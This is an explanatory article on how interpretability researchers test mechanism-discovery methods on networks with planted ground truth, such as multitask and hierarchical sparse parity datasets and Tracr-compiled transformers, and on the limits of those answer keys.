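# Testing mechanism discovery on networks with planted skills

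## What planted testbeds are for

A planted testbed is a neural network or dataset that researchers build so that they know beforehand which skills, algorithms or features it contains. They use it to test discovery methods, which take a network and propose a set of its mechanisms without anyone first picking a behaviour to explain. A mechanism here is a part of the network's computation that produces the output on some inputs and is idle on others. Researchers can mark a method's answer right or wrong by comparing it with the planted set. They can't do this for an ordinary language model, because nobody has the correct list of its mechanisms.

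Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and put incompleteness first among its limits. An analysis can correctly identify one pathway behind a behaviour but miss the others, which makes it hard to tell whether the known pathway is sufficient.

### Weights, activations and circuits

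A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the calculation's intermediate results, so they differ from input to input. The loss measures how wrong the output is. Its gradient has one slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. Training changes the weights in many small steps against the gradient. The gradient on a single example also roughly indicates which weights matter for that example, and some discovery methods rely on this.

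Most language models are transformers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer carries a vector of activations, the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Attention heads move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its result to the stream. Barez and colleagues therefore write the stream at any layer as the input's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can describe one component's contribution separately and remove it.

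Taking a part away to see what changes is ablation. The researcher may set the part to zero, to its average value, or to the value it has on some other input. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, score a group of weights *g* by the change in average loss when they remove it:

ablation score(*g*) = | average of (loss with *g* intact − loss with *g* removed) |

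An exact score needs fresh runs of the network for every group. Where that costs too much, they use the gradient instead:

estimated score(*g*) = | gradient · (weights after removal − weights before) |

One gradient is then enough for all groups. The estimate is a linear extrapolation from the network's current weights, so it may be very inaccurate, since removing a part can be a large change.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measure faithfulness as (*m*(C) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(G) − *m*(∅)), where *m* is the model's preference for the correct answer over a chosen wrong one, C is the circuit, G is the full network and ∅ is the network with every part of the circuit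 ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full network, and 0 means it does no better than ∅.

### Starting from a behaviour, and starting from none

Most circuit research starts from a chosen behaviour. A researcher picks a task, such as predicting the name "Mary" at the end of a sentence in which John gives her something, collects prompts that test it, and searches for a small circuit that preserves the model's performance. The researcher uses the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it preserves that performance, both to guide the search and to check the result.

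However, this check can fail to reveal that a circuit combines two mechanisms, because such a circuit can still be highly faithful. Rai and colleagues took pairs of tasks that a model handles by different mechanisms, mixed their prompts half and half, and ran standard circuit discovery on the mixture. One pair was arithmetic and entity binding, which means recalling which object a prompt placed in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The single circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, about as good as or better than the circuits found for each task alone. 98% of its connections also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits.

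Discovery without a chosen behaviour is an attempt to let the divisions come out of the network. The methods differ in what they return.

Some methods return groups of inputs. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks learn indivisible skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. To look for quanta, they computed the gradient of a small language model's loss on each of 10,000 tokens and grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions. In one group, the tokens continued numerical sequences. They said explicitly that such groups provide examples of skills for others to study, but no mechanistic understanding of the quanta.

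Other methods return pieces of the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts that add up to the original matrices. They optimised the parts so that only a few are needed for any one input, and any combination of the rest can be removed without harming the output. A third family returns directions in activations. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

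All of these are harder to check than a circuit for a named task, because there is no agreed set of inputs to test on and no single performance figure to preserve. Even the number of mechanisms is unknown in advance, so Michaud, Liu and colleagues tried many settings for the number of groups. Researchers are left to judge whether the output makes sense, which is a weak test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on real language-model activations while holding key parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

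Agreeing on a better checking procedure doesn't solve the problem either, because the procedure also needs checking. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that validating a procedure means testing whether it can tell true circuits from false ones, and nobody knows the true circuits of the models researchers care about. Those models may not even have true mechanisms to find. Bushnaq and colleagues call their weight components candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this assumes such things exist outside toy networks.

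### Skills, algorithms and features

What researchers plant can be a skill, an algorithm or a set of features, and each gives them a different kind of answer key.

Researchers plant skills in a network through its training data. They build a dataset that mixes several separate problems, or subtasks, and train an ordinary network on it. The usual example is multitask sparse parity, a collection of small puzzles about strings of bits. The researchers then know which subtask each input belongs to, what the right answer is, and how often each subtask came up in training. But a skill is defined only by the inputs it handles and the answers it gives, so they still don't know how the network produces those answers or whether it has a separate mechanism for each subtask.

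Several experiments show that knowing which skill was planted in a network is not the same as knowing which mechanism the network uses. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied networks that had learned modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock face. With the same training set, small changes in settings or starting weights led to different kinds of algorithm, and some networks ran more than one in parallel. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, planted a hierarchy in which harder subtasks build on easier "parent" ones. They kept the functions to be learned the same but varied how often each subtask came up in training. When the harder subtasks and their parents came up about equally often, the network learned the parents first. When the harder ones came up five times as often, it learned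 most of them before their parents, which fits a direct shortcut better than the planted hierarchy.

Where a network stores a skill is just as uncertain. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained networks on two families of subtasks, then removed neurons to try to keep the ability to do one family and eliminate the other. Some ability on the unwanted family often returned after a little more training. The degree of entanglement between the two varied with the random seed, so the dataset alone did not determine it.

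Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) report the most extreme result in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. These numbers are surely due in part to weak criteria, but the obvious fix, preferring the smallest circuit, did not single out one explanation. The number of explanations did fall when a network had to learn several gates at once (up to four), which is mildly encouraging for testbeds with many subtasks.

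*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about what the model itself does. Planting a skill establishes only the first kind, while discovery methods try to find the second. If a method fails to recover the planted subtasks, the method may be bad, or the network may not split the task into those subtasks.

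A successful result is ambiguous too. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) tested a method for grouping inputs on a transformer that had learned both modular addition and modular division. The method separated the two operations cleanly, but each operation had its own input vocabulary, so a procedure that looked only at the input tokens would also have separated them. Adam and colleagues say they do not understand the network well enough to establish whether its two implementations are independent.

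Some testbeds have algorithms written directly into their weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into a working transformer. The researcher knows which component carries out which step, so the answer key describes mechanisms. But success on such a network doesn't show that a method would work on one that learned its weights. Gupta and colleagues object that most weights and activations in Tracr's transformers are zero and that no features are in superposition, so no layer stores more features than it has dimensions. They built more natural-looking transformers by training them to follow a prescribed circuit. Each of these does only one task, so they suit tests of circuit-finding but are a poor test of methods meant to separate many mechanisms.

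Features go into synthetic activations, and for this no trained network is necessary. The researcher draws a set of random directions **f**₁, **f**₂, … and generates vectors of the form

**x** = Σ *b*ᵢ *c*ᵢ **f**ᵢ

where *b*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if not, and *c*ᵢ is its strength. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. The researcher knows every direction and every occasion on which it was active, a completeness that the other two kinds of plant rarely offer. But the vectors do not come from any computation, so they can reveal nothing about mechanisms. They also take for granted that real activations are sums of this sort. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, accordingly present their large planted-feature benchmark as a lower bound: an autoencoder that fails when the assumption holds by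 construction has little hope on a real model.

Some testbeds fall between these kinds. The toy model of superposition, a popular one, is a tiny network that learns to squeeze many features through a narrow layer. Nobody sets its weights by hand, so its mechanisms have to be inferred. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that only some of the weights are used on any one input, and derives from this a set of matrices it calls "reasonable candidates" for the ground truth. The inference is plausible, but if it is wrong, a method's score against those matrices may not show whether it found the network's real mechanisms.

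### The steps of a test

Whatever the plant, a complete test goes through the same steps, and a weakness in an early one carries through to the final score.

1. Choose what to plant. The choice has to suit the method's output: planted directions are no use for testing a method that groups inputs. It also settles how simple the problem is. In multitask sparse parity every input is monogenic, meaning that its answer depends on a single quantum. Michaud, Liu and colleagues suspect that most tokens in natural text are polygenic and depend on several.

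2. Build it, by training a network on the dataset, computing weights from a program, or sampling the activations.

3. Check that the plant is there. For a skill, the minimum is that the network answers correctly on every subtask, which still leaves the mechanism open. For an algorithm, the researcher can replace a component's activations with those from another input and see whether the output changes as the program predicts. Components outside the planned circuit need the same treatment, since Gupta and colleagues found that an earlier training procedure could leave them influencing the output even when the planned ones behaved perfectly.

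4. Run the method without the planted labels. Information can leak in here through the settings. In some of their experiments Rai and colleagues told their grouping method how many variants of a task the data contained, a number nobody would have for a real model.

5. Score the output against the planted set, and do the same for a null baseline, a deliberately uninformed method that a real one must beat. Rai and colleagues used random grouping. On the seven pairs of task variants with the clearest evidence of different mechanisms, circuits from their method's groups showed a clear boundary between the variants in four. Random groups showed a boundary in two. Four out of seven looks less impressive once one knows that.

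6. Decide what the score says about real models. A failure is the easier result to interpret, provided the third step was sound: the method missed something that was there, under conditions usually kinder than those in a pretrained model. How much a success proves is a matter of dispute, since it depends on how far the testbed resembles the networks that people want to understand.

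## Planting skills through the training data

Michaud, Liu and colleagues built multitask sparse parity to test the quantization hypothesis, a theory of how networks learn. The task has since served as a testbed too. The hypothesis has three parts. First, many prediction problems break down into quanta. Second, some quanta are useful more often than others, so a well-trained network learns them roughly in order of usefulness. Third, the share of inputs that need the *k*th most useful quantum follows a power law, proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), where α is positive.

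The hypothesis is an attempt to explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly with scale while particular abilities seem to appear all at once. Suppose every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the inputs that need it. After a network has learned the first *n* quanta, the loss that remains to be removed is proportional to the share of inputs that need one of the others:

Σ 1/*k*^(α+1), summed over all *k* > *n*, ≈ 1/(α *n*^α)

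Each quantum causes a sudden drop in loss on its own inputs, but the drops average out to a smooth curve. It is uncertain whether text has this structure, and Michaud, Liu and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They therefore made a dataset in which the skills are separate and the power law holds by construction, and checked whether networks trained on it behaved as the theory predicts.

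### Building the dataset

1. Choose *n* task bits. On every input each of them is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. For each subtask *i*, pick *k* of the *n* positions at random. This subset, *S*ᵢ, stays fixed from then on.
3. Put one control bit per subtask in front of the task bits. On any input exactly one control bit is 1 (a "one-hot" code), and it marks the subtask.
4. Label the input with the parity of the task bits in that subtask's subset: 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 if an odd number are.
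5. Draw subtask *i* with probability *p*ᵢ = 1/(*Z* *i*^(α+1)), where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A tiny version could have three subtasks, eight task bits and *k* = 2. The random draw might give the second subtask positions 2 and 7, and the third subtask positions 3 and 6.

| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010 | 11000110 | positions 2 and 7: 1, 1 | 0 |
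| 010 | 11000100 | positions 2 and 7: 1, 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 11001110 | positions 2 and 7: 1, 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 11000110 | positions 3 and 6: 0, 1 | 1 |

Flipping bit 7 changes the answer to the second subtask, but flipping bit 5 doesn't. Moving the control bit changes which positions matter, so the same eight task bits can have a different label.

The original experiments used 500 subtasks, 100 task bits, *k* = 3 and α = 0.4. The networks were MLPs with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a smaller version of the task, with three subtasks of four task bits each and 15 input bits in all. The paper tests sparse autoencoders on a network trained on this task because the number of meaningful features has a known upper bound, though a bound gives less to check the results against than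 a list of the features would.

### Why parity, and why uneven frequencies

Parity is a good choice because a network gains no accuracy from using a nearly correct subset of bits. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), a study of how networks learn a single sparse parity, points out that the parity of a guessed subset of positions has no correlation with the label unless the subset is exactly right. With 100 task bits and *k* = 3, there are 161,700 possible subsets. A network that answers reliably must depend on all three of the right bits, so there is little doubt about what the skill is. The difficulty is also adjustable, because the number of training steps grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of *k*.

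In parity, every subtask has the same two answers, about equally often, so a discovery method can't separate the subtasks by their outputs. Separating subtasks by output is harder to rule out in language. Most of the groups that Michaud, Liu and colleagues found in a language model contained tokens with the same predicted word or symbol.

The control bits, however, identify each input's subtask, and ordinary text has no such labels. A procedure could sort every input correctly by reading only these bits, without examining the network. The bits can also help a method that does examine the network, because the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. The weights attached to a control bit can have a nonzero gradient only on that bit's own subtask. The gradients for two inputs from the same subtask therefore share a feature that need not reflect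 how the network computes parity.

The subsets can overlap, which makes the problem harder. With the original settings, each task bit belongs to 15 subtasks on average, and a typical subtask shares at least one bit with about 44 others. A network might reuse some of the same computation for subtasks that share bits, in which case the 500 planted subtasks would not correspond to 500 separate mechanisms.

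The frequencies matter most when a researcher draws a sample to run a method on. In 10,000 inputs from the original distribution, the expected counts are about 3,450 for the most common subtask, 137 for the tenth, 5 or 6 for the hundredth and 0.6 for the rarest. The expected count falls below one at about the 337th subtask, and on average more than a hundred subtasks don't occur at all, so no method could find 500 groups in such a sample. The ten most common subtasks make up nearly three quarters of the inputs, so a method could sort most of the sample correctly and still miss 490 skills. A researcher could instead draw equal numbers from every subtask, but that test would be much easier and, if the quantization hypothesis is right, less like language.

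### What the learning curves confirm

A network that guesses between two options has a loss of 1 bit. Michaud, Liu and colleagues counted a subtask as learned when the average test loss on its inputs fell below 0.1 bits. The loss on each subtask stays flat for a while and then drops steeply, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks. The average loss over all subtasks falls smoothly, as the theory predicts.

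Researchers need these curves to establish what was planted. The dataset contains 500 subtasks, but a small network, or one that stopped training early, will have learned only some of them, and the answer key should list only those. A subtask's frequency does not perfectly predict whether a network will learn it. Results across network sizes were noisier than results across dataset sizes, and the authors suspect that the starting weights partly influence which quanta a network learns. When the networks trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset, the average test loss reached its lowest point before they had learned every subtask that they would eventually learn. The common rule of keeping the network with the lowest test loss therefore yields fewer skills than letting training continue.

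A network can also be learning while its loss curve is flat. Barak and colleagues found that training steadily strengthens the correct solution during the plateau, even though loss and accuracy do not improve. A discovery method could therefore find a partly formed mechanism for a subtask that looks unlearned on the loss curve, and it would be wrong to count that simply as a false alarm.

Learning time rose less steeply with a subtask's rarity than the theory predicted. A subtask's contribution to the average gradient is proportional to its frequency *p*, so Michaud, Liu and colleagues expected the time to learn it to scale as *p*^(−1). They measured *p*^(−0.81), so a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, not ten times. The average loss also fell faster than predicted, scaling with the number of training steps to the power of about −0.45 instead of −0.29. Putting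 0.81 into the theory's formula changes the predicted exponent only to about −0.35, so the learning times explain only part of the difference. The finite number of subtasks probably contributes too, since the loss falls towards zero as the network runs out of subtasks to learn.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trace the learning times to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient. Adam, which the 2023 experiments used, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. While the network is learning a common skill, that skill dominates the gradient, and the network makes little progress on the rare one. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient shrinks, and Adam scales up the small gradient that is left. When they trained a network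 on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, the rarer one took only about twice as long to learn. They reran multitask sparse parity with four different settings of Adam, and the loss exponents changed with the settings. With the best settings, the exponents mostly lay between the original theory's predictions and those of a model in which a network learns skills strictly one at a time.

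This is a reason for caution with methods that use the course of training as evidence. Two skills may appear at different times because of their frequencies and the optimiser, so the order is weak evidence of whether the network keeps them in separate places.

### A version that can be solved exactly

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) represents the skill for each subtask *k* as a function *g*ₖ. On inputs where control bit *k* is on, *g*ₖ equals +1 if the parity is even and −1 if it is odd. On all other inputs it is 0. Any two of these functions are orthogonal, meaning their product averages to zero, because no input makes both of them nonzero. The correct output for the whole dataset is the sum of all the *g*ₖ, multiplied by a constant *S* that sets the scale.

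This gives a graded measure of how well a network has learned each skill. The skill strength is the correlation between the network's output *f* and the skill function, averaged over inputs from that subtask:

*R*ₖ = average of *g*ₖ · *f*

It starts near 0 and reaches *S* when the network has mastered the skill.

To predict how *R*ₖ grows, Nam and colleagues replace the network with a much simpler model whose output is the sum of *a*ₖ *b*ₖ *g*ₖ. The skill functions are built in, and training only has to adjust two numbers, *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ, for each skill. Their product is the skill strength. If the two numbers start out equal, gradient descent in very small steps gives

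d*R*ₖ/d*t* = 2 η *p*ₖ *R*ₖ (*S* − *R*ₖ)

where η is the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because *R*ₖ is small, fast in the middle, and slow again as *R*ₖ approaches *S*. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

*R*ₖ(*t*) / *S* = 1 / (1 + (*S*/*R*ₖ(0) − 1) e^(−2 η *p*ₖ *S* *t*))

The frequency *p*ₖ only multiplies time in the equation, so skills with equal starting strengths follow the same curve, stretched in time in proportion to 1/*p*ₖ. The *k*th skill therefore emerges at a time proportional to *k*^(α+1). Although nothing in the equation is discrete, a skill can appear suddenly just because its strength starts small and at first grows faster as it increases. A sharp learning curve is therefore weak evidence that a skill is indivisible.

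A real network has to discover the skill functions, which slows it down. Nam and colleagues allowed for this with one constant, fitted to a network learning a single skill. With that constant, the model predicted fairly well when each of five skills would emerge in a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Similar one-constant fits suggested that this kind of network needs about 800 examples to discover a skill and about four hidden neurons to express it. A transformer's skills also emerged at times proportional to *k*^(α+1). The timing experiments on networks used plain stochastic gradient descent and agreed with the 1/*p* rule, which is consistent with Adam having caused the earlier departure from it.

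The model was less accurate about the late stage of learning a skill. Real networks took longer to reach full strength than it predicted, probably because several neurons contribute to each skill and learn at different speeds. Some networks also used their few hidden neurons for a rarer skill instead of a more common one.

Skill strength is a better answer key for testing a discovery method than a list of learned and unlearned subtasks, because it can show that a skill is half learned. But it still measures only the network's outputs. The skill functions are orthogonal because each input has one control bit on, whatever the network does inside. They would be orthogonal even if two subtasks had the same three task bits, in which case one group of neurons could serve both. The simple model learns its skills independently because Nam and colleagues built it that way, and its success at predicting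 learning curves doesn't show that real networks keep the skills separate internally.

### Skills that combine

In all of these versions, each subtask is independent of the others. Michaud, Liu and colleagues acknowledged that it might make more sense to think of quanta as depending on one another. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark explored this in 2025 with compositional multitask sparse parity, in which the subsets can no longer overlap and several control bits can be on at once. The label is the parity of all the task bits in the subsets whose control bits are on. An input with one control bit on is called atomic, and an input with several on is called composite.

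Suppose three subtasks use positions 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, and the task bits are 110010100. The first subtask's parity is 0 and the third's is 1. If control bits 1 and 3 are both on, the six relevant bits contain three 1s, so the label is 1, which is also the XOR of the two subtask parities. The two results always match because subtasks don't share bits. A shared bit would count twice in the separate parities but only once in the combined one. A network can therefore solve a composite input by computing each subtask's parity and combining the results, or by computing the parity of all the relevant bits directly.

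The large parity is extremely hard to learn directly. The main experiment used 64 task bits, four atomic subtasks of four bits each, and one composite subtask that used all 16 of those bits. When training included all five subtasks in equal numbers, the networks learned the four atomic ones first, and 27 of 40 went on to learn the composite one within two billion examples. When training included only the composite subtask, none of 40 networks learned it, even though it made up all of their examples rather than a fifth.

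The order of learning shows that atomic practice helps, but not that the finished network contains four small mechanisms and a combiner. If one layer computed the four small parities and the next combined them, a second hidden layer should help, and it did: 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the composite subtask, compared with 19 of 40 with one, and the deeper networks were much faster. But the shallow networks, which have no second hidden layer in which to combine the answers, also did far better with atomic inputs than without them. Some of the benefit must therefore come from elsewhere, according to the paper.

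Liu and colleagues trained a network to give three answers at once: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The network began to learn the four-bit parity just after it had finished learning the other two. That order might simply reflect that four bits are harder than two, so as a control they replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits. The network learned this much later. The two smaller skills must therefore have helped, though Liu and colleagues note that the network may have used them only implicitly.

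Composite inputs make the answer key harder to write. If a network does combine the atomic answers, a composite input is polygenic, and a method that puts every input in exactly one group has no correct place for it. The input could form its own group or belong partly to four others. A method that splits up the weights avoids this problem because it can mark several parts as active on the same input. The separate subsets make the task easier, since each atomic skill now reads bits that no other atomic skill uses. Even so, pruning showed that networks can entangle their skills on this task.

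### Skills arranged in a tree

Hierarchical sparse parity, which Minniti and colleagues introduced in September 2026, gives the skills an explicit order by arranging the subtasks as nodes in a set of trees. Each node computes the parity (XOR) of its own small subset of the input bits, usually two. A root node's answer is this parity. Every other node combines its parity with its parent's answer using NAND, which gives 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise.

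Suppose a root, its child and its grandchild all have an XOR of 1 on some input. The root's answer is 1, the child's is NAND(1, 1) = 0, and the grandchild's is NAND(0, 1) = 1. Each training example contains only the input bits, an arbitrary label for the node and the final answer, without the tree, the subsets or the intermediate answers.

The target uses NAND because XOR would undo the hierarchy. An XOR of XORs is one larger parity, regardless of the order of combination. With NAND, moving a node to another level generally changes the function, so the target depends on the tree.

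NAND also biases the answers, which makes this task quite different from compositional parity. For a child of a root, the answer is 1 on three quarters of inputs, so a network can be right 75% of the time by always outputting 1. Accuracy is therefore a poor check on whether it has learned the skill. Minniti and colleagues used a correlation-like coefficient that ignores this bias, and counted a function as learned once the coefficient had stayed above 0.8 for five evaluations.

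Partial knowledge also lowers the loss. If a network knows one of the two inputs to a NAND, then half the time that input is 0 and the answer is certainly 1. The other half of the time, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average loss is half a bit, compared with about 0.81 bits for knowing neither input. In a run with 32 subtasks, each combining a private part with a part shared by several subtasks, the loss on one subtask settled near half a bit. The network had learned the private part by step 750 but learned the shared part only by step 12,550. A loss curve that levels off partway down is thus a sign that the skill has parts. Minniti and colleagues add that it doesn't prove the network computes the parts separately.

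Because partial knowledge helps, a network can learn a child directly, piece by piece, from the child's own examples. Minniti and colleagues varied how often each subtask appeared in the data and showed that this affects which route the network takes. They used trees with two levels, and every network eventually learned all 48 functions.

| How often a child came up, relative to its parent | Children learned before their parents |
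|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

The theory explains this by treating the time to learn a skill as proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by its frequency. Learning the parent skill first should make the child skill easier, but if the child comes up often enough, the network learns it before the parent.

The order in which the networks learn the functions doesn't settle the mechanism. Minniti and colleagues tried to reconstruct the networks' loss curves from the list of functions learned so far, in two ways. The first counted a child as solved once the network had learned it, and the second also required the network to have learned its parent. At a ratio of 5, the first version fitted better, with a typical error of 0.07 bits compared with 0.14. At 1.1, the two versions gave identical curves because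 the parents always came first. A network would learn the parent first if it reused the parent's answer, but also if the parent were simply easier. A separate tree with 60 nodes and more levels suggests that depth has a weak effect. Learning time there was almost exactly inversely proportional to frequency, and each extra level added only about 14%.

If a discovery method finds a separate mechanism for each child in the ratio-5 networks and no link to the parent, marking it wrong for missing the hierarchy might well be a mistake.

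## Planting algorithms in the weights

Researchers who write an algorithm into a network's weights know how the network works, but it may barely resemble a trained one. Much of the work on these testbeds has been an attempt to make them more like trained networks while keeping their mechanisms known.

### From source code to attention heads

RASP (the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced it in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A researcher can work out from a RASP program how many layers and attention heads a transformer would need to run it.

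A RASP variable is a sequence with one value for each token position. Two variables are built in. For the input "hello", `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Elementwise operations change the value at each position using only values at that position, as an MLP does. A program moves information between positions, as an attention head does, by using `select` and `aggregate` together. `select` makes a table of which positions each position reads from, and `aggregate` averages the values at those positions.

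Tracr turns such programs into transformers. The main example that Lindner and colleagues give is `frac_prevs`, which computes at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1, and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

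1. Draw the program as a graph. `tokens` and `indices` feed into the operations, and `frac_prevs` is the output.
2. Work out which values each variable can take. `is_x` can be 0 or 1. With three tokens, `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. Translate each operation separately. `is_x` becomes an MLP. `prevs` becomes the part of an attention head that decides where to look, and `aggregate` becomes the part that decides what to copy from there.
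4. Assign the pieces to layers. The head needs `is_x`, so it has to come after the MLP. Tracr's transformers always start with attention and then alternate, so the first attention layer does nothing, the first MLP computes `is_x`, the second attention layer computes `frac_prevs`, and the last MLP does nothing.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, which no other variable uses at any layer.
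6. Write out the weight matrices.

The finished network's residual stream has 14 labeled dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including one called `tokens:x` and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. At each position, the MLP reads the token dimensions and writes a 1 or a 0 into `is_x`. The attention head attends equally to the current position and all earlier ones, and writes the average of their `is_x` values into `frac_prevs`. The complete answer key is therefore one MLP, one head and the two variables they write.

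### Compressing the result

The network was not trained, and it differs noticeably from networks that were. Most of its weights are zero, and each variable has its own axis, so a method that only looked at one dimension at a time would find every variable. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models use.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks denser by compressing the residual stream. They froze the compiled weights and trained one extra matrix, which squeezes whatever a component writes into fewer dimensions and expands it again when another component reads it. The training minimised

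error in the final output + Σ (original layer output − compressed layer output)², summed over layers

The `frac_prevs` program worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8 dimensions, the variables that matter (`tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly kept their own directions. The dimensions for the letters a, b and c, which the program doesn't need, disappeared. The position labels overlapped with one another, and `is_x` overlapped partly with `tokens:x`, which carries almost the same information. This lets researchers study superposition in a network whose variables they already know.

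However, compression can also change the algorithm. Lindner and colleagues compressed a network compiled from a program that sorts numbers by working out each number's target position and moving it there. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. The compiled network had used one dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. They acknowledge that the compiler's labels are then no longer an exact ground truth. Gupta and colleagues add that compression does not change the network's structure, so components that were entirely zero are still there.

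### A library of programs, and networks that read them back

RASP is awkward to write, which limited the supply of compiled networks. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, asked GPT-4 to write programs for 121 simple tasks, such as replacing each element of a list with the parity of its position. It got 49 right, and they wrote the rest by hand. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, but the longest uses 43, and the largest compiled transformer has 2.7 million parameters. In a separate test on 101 of the tasks, GPT-4-turbo solved 57 in RASP with up to five attempts per task, and 96% in Python. These are models from 2024, so the gap is weak evidence of what current models can do.

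Thurnherr and Scheurer checked each program on 1,000 inputs and then ran the compiled transformer on the same inputs. The second check is necessary because Tracr produces wrong weights for some valid programs, including some that average numerical values over several positions. Both checks compare only outputs, so researchers infer from how the compiler works that the weights follow the program's steps. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing methods but not for developing them, because trained weights are much less sparse than compiled ones.

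With enough programs, a network can learn to read weights directly. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a transformer to produce the program when given the weight matrices. On 1,000 further programs, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs behaved the same way as the original. (The abstract's figure of more than 30% exact matches comes from a setting in which the decompiler saw the correct preceding code at every step.)

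The decompiler may have found the mechanism more than 26% of the time, since different code can describe the same computation, but less than 73% of the time, since programs can reach the same answers by different steps. Some of the test programs may well have appeared in training, because about 5% of programs in a sample of 10,000 were duplicates and the training set was more than fifty times larger. The decompiler is about a thousand times larger than the networks it reads, so it can't simply be scaled up to language models. The test is still unusual for compiled networks, because the method gets only the weights and has to work out what they do.

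### Training a network to follow a program

Researchers can also use a program to train an ordinary network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which assigns each variable in a high-level model, such as a compiled program, to a component of the network. It then trains each component to play the role of its variable.

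The central operation is the interchange intervention, an ablation that runs the network on one input (the base) but replaces one component's activations with those from another input (the source). Suppose the program is `frac_prevs`, the base is "xacx" and the source is "axxa". Replacing the base's `is_x` values with the source's changes the program's output from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. If an MLP in the trained network computes `is_x`, swapping its activations should change the network's output in the same way.

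Gupta and colleagues noticed that this procedure never swaps the components without an assigned part. Nothing stops those components from taking over some of the calculation. Their strict version therefore swaps them as well, and penalises the network if its answer changes. In the example, swapping the activations of an unassigned head has to leave the output at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. There are three loss terms, each averaged over pairs of inputs:

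- interchange loss = difference between the program's output and the network's output after the same swap in both
- strictness loss = difference between the correct output for the base input and the network's output after a swap outside the circuit
- behaviour loss = difference between the correct output and the network's output with no swap

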